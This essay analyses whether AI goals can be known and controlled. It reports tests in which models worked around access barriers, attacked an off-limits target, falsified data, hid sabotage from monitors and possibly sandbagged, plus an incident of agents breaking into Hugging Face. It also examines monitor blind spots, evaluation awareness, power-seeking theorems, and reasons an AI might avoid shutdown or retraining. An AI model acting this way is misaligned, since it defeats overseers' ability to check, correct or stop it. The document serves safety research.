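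Even in simple mathematical models, an agent's choices may not reveal its goals if its preferences change over time. Many people would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30 days, but would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, so their preference depends on when they choose. For agents that discount the future in this way, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover enough about the reward to identify the best policy for it.

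If AI systems have no grand long-term goal, that is partly good news. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, developers need systems that follow instructions in safe ways, not systems whose long-term aims people would be happy to see optimised to the extreme. This more modest aim would not require anyone to read a system's ultimate values. But the overseer in the example could not find out by supervised testing even whether her system followed instructions. The patchwork also may not last. Pachocki expects some future agents to pursue objectives of their own, and very different objectives can call for the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on.

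### Testing behaviour

The most direct check is to put a system in a situation where misconduct would benefit it and see what it does. OpenAI ran many such tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It built several of them after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have practised on them. In one experiment, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in a part of the surrounding system that they had no right to attack. In another, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, let each model take the final turn, and had a monitor flag serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking.

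| OpenAI's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted, off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused misaligned outcomes in simulated office work, without extra rules | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in the replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Showed awareness of a test in its reasoning on the replayed tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

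Misconduct fell a lot across quite different settings. This deserves weight, and it is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. But Astra also showed awareness of being tested more than three times as often on the replayed tasks, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better for that reason.

Evaluation awareness, as researchers call this, can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Apollo later tested Astra in six simulated environments and found it in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36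 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and there were only three days for testing.

OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding the replayed tasks in which either model had written anything that suggested it was aware of a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly expressed awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But this check would miss a model that recognised a test without writing anything to suggest it.

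Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified the flaws. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, its 60 attacks are weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI is still investigating. But OpenAI notes that in real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. Good behaviour towards targets a model believes are real gives little protection if the model can mistake real targets for simulated ones.

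### Reading the reasoning

Current reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other AI systems read this text to look for unwanted aims. The text can show why a model acted as it did, which its actions alone often can't. For instance, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers may not show whether it lacked the skill or was sandbagging, meaning it underperformed on purpose.

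Monitoring a model's chain of thought works partly by luck, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025). The transformer architecture forces models to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggled to keep information out of the text even when told to. OpenAI tried to preserve this transparency by rewarding results without supervising the reasoning behind them. Pachocki explains that training then gives a model no direct incentive to keep a bad objective out of its chain of thought. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

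With Astra, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is aiming at. OpenAI gave its models exam questions and told them what form their reasoning should take, such as all lowercase. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Writing in lowercase is harmless in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for other purposes. Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer.

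OpenAI then measured how well a monitor could infer what a model had done. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes less, and in several tests it nearly disappears when the chains of thought are longer. The gap remained in a test with health questions. OpenAI changed the question in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, which would have misled a reader about why the answers changed.

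OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, to test how far monitoring could be trusted in the worst case. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent level of alarm in the monitoring system the company uses. A specialised monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning missed almost nothing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to misconduct that requires no written reasoning.

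The worst gap is in detecting sandbagging. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by the news site Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like. That is a worry rather than a finding, but OpenAI might not be able to rule it out with its present tools.

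Weaker monitoring also casts some doubt on the drop from 73 flags to 34. OpenAI identified misconduct in the replayed coding tasks by judging the models' chains of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, part of the drop could be a drop in detection. The experiment with the planted target is more reliable, because an attack is visible whether or not the model explains it. In *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries about a model that tries fewer tricks but is better at hiding the ones it does try, which he calls "exactly the scary combination".

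Pachocki thinks better methods could restore some of the lost visibility, but the pressures that reduce it affect more than one model. AI agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. New architectures could reduce visibility further. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They fear that other companies will extend the technique until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

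### Looking inside

The mathematical results about ambiguous behaviour still leave one way to identify an AI's goals, which is to inspect its internal activity. Two systems with the same behaviour can differ internally, and developers can inspect an AI in far more detail than anyone can inspect a brain. To find out whether the tools for doing this work, researchers need to test them on models in which they already know what is hidden.

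In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 AI models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They trained the models not to confess. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model without knowing which behaviour it had. It had one set of tools at a time, and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

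The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could use only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which needed no access to the suspect model's internal activity, raised this to 58.0%. Another model wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, and the investigator searched the continuations for clues. Tools that read or altered internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, but made hardly any difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One technique meant to make models more honest cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

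The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But ten guesses is generous, and the investigator knew there was something to find. The best tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned from examples and had the tougher training against confession. This is more worrying, because a dangerous system that concealed its aims would presumably be closer to these models than to the easy cases. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could turn up relevant evidence without helping the investigator, because it underused the tool, could not tell which evidence was relevant, or failed to form a hypothesis from it.

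Anthropic's interpretability research of 2026 tries to make the evidence inside a model easier to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures the average effect of a model's internal activity on its later output in many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the activity is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call this set of representations the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to retrieve the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities, according to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*.

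This is encouraging for overseers, since some of the model's deliberate thinking seems to pass through the J-space, which people can partly read, perhaps even when the model writes nothing down. But most of what the model does, including fluent speech and simple recall, bypasses the J-space, and some undesirable habits might too. Knowing which concepts are active also doesn't reveal the model's goals. If "inspector" were active in the J-space, people would learn that the model had an inspector in mind, but not whether it meant to help or deceive her. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, questioned the team over several rounds, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response. This outside scrutiny was useful, though its focus was consciousness.

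Another Anthropic method, natural language autoencoders, translates a model's internal activity into plain English. It has revealed cases where Claude recognized that it was being tested without saying so, according to Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026), an article written by an AI model. If this holds up, researchers could check for this unspoken awareness, which OpenAI's correction leaves out. They would still need to know how often the translations are right, because even fluent ones can be wrong.

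### What would count as progress

The most convincing evidence would be for people using a tool to predict correctly how a system will act in a kind of situation it has never met, where two plausible goals would lead to different actions. Researchers could also train many pairs like the two instruction-following systems in the example and give them to auditors who don't know which system is which. The auditors could look inside the systems but could observe their behaviour only in situations where both systems expected checks. Guessing would identify about half the pairs correctly. If the auditors got nearly all of them right, that would show that a tool can find a difference that supervised behaviour cannot reveal.

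Auditing methods would also have to avoid flagging models that have no hidden aim. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted secret, so its success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none. This error rate matters a great deal if hidden aims are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has such an aim, and a tool flags 90% of these but also 10% of the others. Only about 8% of the flagged models would then have a hidden aim, and a company under pressure to release its model would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

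Researchers use planted secrets as a stand-in for goals that arise unplanned over a long training run, but nobody yet knows how closely the two resemble each other. There would be more reason to trust a tool if it found an unplanned goal in a real model and the developers then confirmed the finding, for instance by altering the internal activity the tool had identified and checking that the model's behaviour changed as expected. The tool would have to pass this test again with each new generation, because success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on a more capable successor.

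Developers can also decide how much readability to give up for capability. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises. If it published that limit as a number, outsiders could hold the company to it, but the limit would not bind anyone else. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo therefore urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, telling him that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might."

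## What follows for human control if the goals stay unknown?

If a superintelligence is already at work and nobody can tell what its goals are, we need further premises to conclude, as many writers on AI risk do, that people would lose control of it. These premises must cover what the goals are likely to be and what the system would do to achieve them. Ignorance of someone's goals is not usually dangerous. Few patients know what their dentist ultimately wants from life, and it hardly matters, because the dentist is human, has limited power and can lose her licence.

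### The classical argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated two of these premises in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. A system could have superhuman skill at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on one island. Even if there are moral truths that would move every fully rational being, a system could plan brilliantly without grasping them. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a system a particular goal is easy in practice.

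Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same means useful. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as it had nothing better to do. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives" that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

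With some premises that often go unstated, this gives the following argument:

1. Intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a system's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals.
2. If nobody knows a system's goal, people should treat it as a random draw from all possible goals.
3. Most possible goals make it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A superintelligence would pursue these means and could overcome anyone who stood in its way.
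5. So people would probably lose control of a superintelligence whose goals they don't know.

In 2012, Bostrom claimed only part of this. He allowed that designers might succeed in giving a system the goal they intended, and concluded only that people "cannot blithely assume" that a system with an alien goal would leave their interests alone. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines a stronger version from Bostrom's 2014 book, which outlines an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

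### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model an agent's world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. Each state has a reward, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave.

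A small example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent can let people switch it off, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in situation A, B or C. It cares about its average reward over the long run, so only the final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to "off", A, B and C in 24 ways. In 6 of them "off" gets the highest reward, and the optimal agent accepts shutdown. In the other 18 it stays on. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function, rearrange which states get which rewards, and count how many rearrangements favour each choice.

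They define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward the agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If we draw each reward at random between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. The state from which the agent can still choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average highest value of three draws. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, although nothing in the model corresponds to ambition or fear. In Pac-Man, likewise, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual score.

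The theorems hold for optimal agents in finite worlds, and the clearest results about shutdown assume that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. In real tasks, an agent can usually observe only part of its situation, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also say they have no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

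Suppose the agent has taken over in situation A but lives alongside people in B and C. Takeover is then the best outcome in 6 of the 24 cases, as often as shutdown. So a proof that most goals favour staying on does not prove that most goals favour takeover. To prove that, we would have to show that takeover opens up more possible futures than coexistence does. It might, because an agent with more resources can do more things, but the answer depends on facts about the world and on how finely we divide the futures when we count them.

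Later work relaxes the assumption that the agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any decision-maker that can be redirected from one outcome to any of several others by changing its goal or some other setting. Such a decision-maker can choose badly, or partly at random, and still tend towards the larger set of outcomes. The paper gives a "stubborn" rule, which picks the same option whatever the setting, as an example its theorem does not cover. A system that accepted shutdown whatever its other goals would be stubborn in this sense. The theorem does not rule out corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, but it does show that an easily redirected system would not tend towards it.

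### Useful to have, but worth the cost?

Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be valuable to a superintelligence from the claim that it would be rational for the system to pursue it. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the chance of achieving a goal counts as promoting it, resources promote almost every goal, but often by too little to be worth the effort of acquiring them.

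Defenders of the classical argument reply that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume the drawbacks are small is to assume something about its desires. His answer is stronger for drawbacks like effort or delay, which an alien mind might or might not dislike, than for the risk of failure, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed, whatever it wants.

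Gallow then accepts for the sake of argument that the system's desires are random, and calculates what it would choose. The system can care about what it does along the way as well as about the outcome, so one that wants digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people into computer parts. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Over longer sequences of choices, he finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He also finds that the system is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

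Gallow mostly disagrees with Turner and colleagues about what their result means. If the agent cares only about which of the example's four final states it reaches, his assumptions also give a 75% chance that it stays on, because shutting down leads to one state and staying on lets it choose the best of the other three. He argues that having more choices later is different from surviving. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

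The bias towards keeping present desires matters most directly for control, since an agent that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to resist retraining. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that once an agent has dropped a goal, it isn't failing to take the means to anything it still wants. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a system that plans ahead could still protect its goals because doing so leads to more of what it currently wants, and that would be enough to make it resist retraining.

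Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, makes a less technical objection about the effort and resources a takeover would require. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she says that she wants some good romance, and that ruling the universe would probably help if it took no effort or resources. But it would take so much of both that she finds the idea laughable as a step towards almost any human goal. A takeover would be easier for a superintelligence, but the classical argument leaves open how much easier, and so whether it would be the best plan. Time matters too, since a chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game shouldn't spend the afternoon raising money for better training.

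An agent can also want power without wanting all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states compete for power without obliterating every rival, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Grace adds that the classical argument would also imply that corporations will end human control of the world. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, are far more capable than any individual, and seek power, yet few people expect that outcome. One can answer that corporations consist of people and aren't very coherent. Grace agrees that such differences may matter, but says that the argument then has to include them. I would expect a superintelligence to lack at least the restraint of being made up of people, and the less its work depends on people, the weaker the comparison with corporations becomes.

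### Unknown does not mean random

The weakest premise is that an unknown goal can be treated as a random draw. People train AIs, so not knowing an AI's goal doesn't make every possible goal equally likely. Similarly, most arrangements of letters are gibberish, but nobody expects gibberish in a novel she hasn't read, because somebody wrote it. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and Gallow sets the objection aside to examine the rest of the argument. In the four-state example, developers who consistently reward a system for accepting shutdown are trying to produce one of the 6 cases, so the count of 18 out of 24 is a poor guide to how likely they are to fail.

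Grace thinks training could bring a system's values close to human ones. An older worry was that leaving out a single component of human values, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. She compares such an omission to drawing a face without a nose, which a child drawing from memory might do but image generators trained on many faces almost never do. People's values also differ, so a system might be acceptable without a perfect match.

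But a system that understands human values perfectly might not care about them, whereas an image generator only has to produce the right pictures. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) imagines agents trained to get bananas in a setting where they have to understand people. They might come to know better than their trainers what "aligned behaviour" means, and behave that way whenever it earned them bananas. The trainers direct the whole process and still select agents whose goal is bananas. The example therefore doesn't depend on AI systems spontaneously starting to "grow their own goals", independent of human direction, an idea that a sceptical essay in Persuasion rejects.

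The question is therefore how far the effects of training carry over to new situations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adapts the theorems to address it. The paper considers only "training-compatible" goals, which fit what the agent learned to do in training, rather than all possible goals. It assumes that the agent learns a goal and that each compatible goal is equally likely. Under these assumptions, an agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown.

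In the four-state example, if training never involved any of the four final states, it rules out none of the 24 arrangements, and 18 still favour staying on. If training did involve them and the agent learned to accept shutdown, only the other 6 remain. The result therefore depends on whether a later situation counts as new. Treating the compatible goals as equally likely ignores how similar situations are, so a system that had accepted shutdown in a thousand varied settings would be judged no more likely to accept it in a slightly different one. Trained systems do generalise, if imperfectly, and experiments can measure how well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the result replaces one idealisation with another. It also reports that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not, in general, optimise reward, and considers it an open question whether today's leading systems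 internally represent shutdown as having negative value.

Good behaviour in training may still not carry over to deployment. A system that understands its situation may see that doing well in training leads to deployment and more influence. Many different goals would give it this reason to behave well, while relatively few involve caring about good behaviour for its own sake. Carlsmith suggests that selecting for good behaviour might therefore produce systems that behave well only as a means to other goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that such a system would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over.

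This argument also relies on counting goals, so it has the same weakness as the classical one. Training might produce simple, direct goals, such as following instructions, more easily than elaborate strategic ones. Carlsmith himself says that how often such problems will arise is an open empirical question. Supervised tests cannot easily answer it, and developers can only simulate the situation that matters most, in which a system could really overpower people, so the first real opportunity will be new to the system in at least that respect. Loss of control is therefore a serious possibility if goals stay unknown, but we cannot reliably estimate its probability from the theorems or from good behaviour in training.

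### Does a superintelligence have to be one agent?

The argument so far assumes a single system that pursues a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead describes superintelligence as a large collection of systems that perform tasks for people, including developing new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services. A translation system could draw on enormous knowledge of the world and still only translate. AI could even speed up AI research this way, since specialised tools can improve the technology without any agent rewriting itself.

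Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to challenge the classical argument. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve narrow, bounded goals that give a system no reason to accumulate resources. A group of such systems need not behave like a single agent, even if each pursues its own goal. People could have competing systems check one another's work. Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, but he does expect "ample risks", including misuse, addictive applications and the possibility that the services make it easier to build dangerous agents.

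Grace describes a related possibility, a system made of a vast number of "if X, then do Y" reflexes that could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to get houses tidied. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, so she thinks buyers might also prefer AI that isn't too single-minded.

Later developments count against the forecast that the market would have little use for agents. Drexler wrote in a chapter title that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". In 2022 Grace described a possible future in which most demand was for systems that transform inputs without pursuing goals, like the image generator DALL-E. Companies have instead put a great deal of effort into agents that plan and act for long periods. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

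Even so, companies run many copies of these agents on separate, limited tasks, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to Bostrom's single superintelligent mind with a lifelong aim. But a limited task doesn't guarantee limited means. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were only supposed to complete a test. To get the safety that Drexler describes, people would have to enforce the limits, for instance by restricting what each system can access and keeping the checkers separate from the systems they check. Competition rewards agents that need less supervision, so the market alone probably won't provide it.

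### What a test is worth

People will often have to decide whether to rely on a system before they know its goals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.9 probability that the goals are good, in which case relying on the system is worth 100, and a 0.1 probability that they are bad, in which case relying on it is worth −1,000. The expected value of relying on it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Declining to use it is worth 0, so people should decline, even though the goals are probably good.

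Now suppose a test uses up 5 units of value, catches 80% of bad systems and never raises a false alarm. People rely on the system only if it passes. Good systems still contribute 90. The test misses a fifth of the bad ones, which leaves a 2% chance of losing 1,000, or −20 on average. The total is therefore 90 − 20 − 5 = 65. A perfect test that used up nothing would bring the total to 90, so in this case people lose 90 through ignorance, and the imperfect test recovers 65 of it. Bostrom mentions the standard definition used here, that information is worth the difference between what the best decisions achieve with it and without it.

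The result depends heavily on how harmful a mistake would be. If people could always withdraw from a bad system in time, the loss from a mistake might be only 50.

| What happens if the goals are bad | Rely on it now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| People lose 1,000 | −10 | 65 |
| People always withdraw in time and lose 50 | 85 | 84 |
| People withdraw in time in 9 cases out of 10 | 75.5 | 82.1 |
| People lose 100,000 | −9,910 | −5 |

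When people can always withdraw, they lose only 5 by not knowing the system's goals, so the test isn't worth running. They can just try the system, as they do with most new software. When a mistake would lose them 100,000, they should decline even if the system passes, so the test is wasted. To be useful at those stakes, it would have to catch more than 99% of bad systems. Knowing a system's goals can therefore partly substitute for being able to stop relying on it, and vice versa. People can accept knowing fairly little about those goals as long as they can back out, but they need much better tests before taking a step they can't undo.

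Competition can distort the decision. If a company would lose 30 by declining because a rival would take the market, relying on the untested system at −10 becomes better than declining. Testing would still be far better than either, but a company that feared losing its lead during the test might skip it.

The table also optimistically assumes that the test catches every kind of bad system equally well. A system that can recognise a test and hide its aims is probably also better at preventing people from withdrawing. Suppose people can withdraw in 9 bad cases out of 10, and the test still catches 80% of bad systems but misses all of those that people cannot withdraw from. Testing first is then worth 74.5, slightly less than the 75.5 from relying on the system at once, because the test catches only systems that people could have stopped anyway.

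## Can a less capable party stay in charge of a more capable one?

People can stop relying on a bad system only if they can still overrule it when it plans better than they do. Nobody has tried to overrule a superintelligence, so writers reason from other unequal relationships. Pessimists usually point to humans' power over animals and empires' power over their subjects, while optimists point to boards that oversee executives and voters who oversee governments.

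### Gorillas, babies and conquered peoples

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and gorillas' future now depends on what people allow. This is true even when people treat them well. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because people decided to protect them, and the gorillas had no part in that decision.

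But gorillas, like Vinge's rabbits, didn't build or train humans. The comparison makes it plausible that the more capable side ends up in charge if the other side does nothing about it, but leaves open what people could do with a system they build themselves.

Geoffrey Hinton has often said that he knows very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His one clear example is a baby, which can control its mother by crying because evolution gave her strong instincts to respond. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. A baby can get food and comfort this way, but it doesn't steer. It can't choose where the family lives or find another mother. It is safe because of what its mother wants, so this is an example of alignment more than control.

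A divided party can lose control to an opponent that is no more intelligent but has better tools. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and the Spanish went on to take over an empire of millions. They were no more intelligent than the Incas, but they had steel and horses, and they arrived after an epidemic and a civil war. Most colonised peoples eventually won independence, partly by mastering the weapons, laws and political ideas of their rulers. If the gap were in intelligence itself, the weaker side might not be able to learn enough to regain control.

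An organisation can dominate one group while another group still has power over it, as the East India Company shows. The Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with its own army. Parliament was months away by ship and poorly informed, but it put the Company under supervision in the late eighteenth century and took over its rule in 1858. It could do this because the directors lived in London under English law and needed Parliament to renew their charter. Most of the Company's Indian subjects knew far more than Parliament about what it was doing, but they had no such power over it.

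### What lets boards supervise experts

A hospital board can supervise surgeons for much the same reasons that a parliament can supervise its central bank. Another surgeon can explain a mistake in words the board members understand, colleagues and competing hospitals have reasons to report bad work, and the courts will uphold a lawful dismissal. Similarly, voters can supervise officials who know far more than they do about roads or vaccines, because opposition parties and journalists look for failures and explain them, and an election can remove the people responsible.

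These arrangements rely on minds of similar ability, rivals who provide information, law and the power to dismiss. A superintelligence would strain all of them. It might have reasons no person could follow, or give simple ones that were persuasive but false. Rival AI systems could criticise its work, but people would have to judge between experts they didn't understand, and the rivals would need a reason to expose each other. Courts and police can enforce a ruling only against someone they can find and overpower. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks, including those inside governments and companies, work only while no actor can vastly "out-think and out-execute the others".

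Dismissal can fail even when the other supports are intact. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and the staff. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and were as intelligent as he was, but the company depended too heavily on him and his supporters for the decision to stand.

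The size of the gap in ability doesn't by itself determine who is in charge. A less capable party can manage a large gap if the outside supports for its authority are strong, but even a small gap can be fatal if it has no power over the other party. If a superintelligence weakened those outside supports, people would need a substitute inside the system, such as the system having its own reason to let them switch it off.

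### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) look for such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by telling a person its plan and waiting for them to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants what the person wants, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If it defers to a person who never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, she allows a good action three times out of four and a bad one once out of four, so deferring is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 2.5.

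| What the AI does | It is unsure (60% chance of +10, 40% of −20) | It is certain of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a faultless person | 6 | 10 |
| Defers to a person who errs a quarter of the time | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The unsure AI does best by deferring, even to the fallible person, because her decision gives it information it lacks. Nobody has to force it to accept the off switch. But an AI that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to the faultless person and loses 2.5 by deferring to the fallible one.

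Greater ability pushes an AI towards the right-hand column. With these payoffs, the AI would do better to bypass the fallible person once it was more than about 86% sure that the action was good, or about 99.5% sure if she erred only once in a hundred cases. A superintelligence would presumably be surer than today's systems about many things, and people would make more mistakes in judging its plans because the plans would be harder to follow.

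*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the AI and the person see different things, even an AI that is helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown. The same payoffs can illustrate why, if we suppose that the AI can tell good actions from bad ones while the person knows only the odds. She will refuse every time, because the average payoff is −2, so deferring to her is worth 0. If the AI acted on what it knows, it would take only the good actions and bring her 6. She could also get the 6 by trusting the AI's report of which actions are good, but then she would not be checking its judgment.

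The argument from the off-switch game assumes that the AI wants what the person wants. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the AI by its own standards and −20 to her, and the AI expects her to refuse. Deferring is then worth 0 to the AI, and acting is worth 10. Uncertainty about her wishes gives it no reason to wait, because it isn't trying to fulfill them. An overseer who can't read the AI's goals can't tell whether the assumption holds. The game therefore gives a reason to want AI systems that care about human preferences and are unsure what they are, but no way to check that somebody has built one.

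### Building in corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set a stronger requirement, that a system accept correction even if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Their test case is a shutdown button. The system should shut down when somebody presses the button, and it should not prevent people from pressing it or manipulate them into pressing it. It should also make sure that any systems it builds behave the same way.

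Designers could reward a system for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose the system expects to gain 100 by continuing its work. If shutting down after a button press is worth 50, the system has a reason to keep people from pressing it. If shutting down is worth 150, the system has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Designers could set the reward to match whatever the system would otherwise have gained, which makes it indifferent to the button. But an indifferent system wouldn't give up even 1 to repair a broken button, and it has no reason to put one in its successors. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

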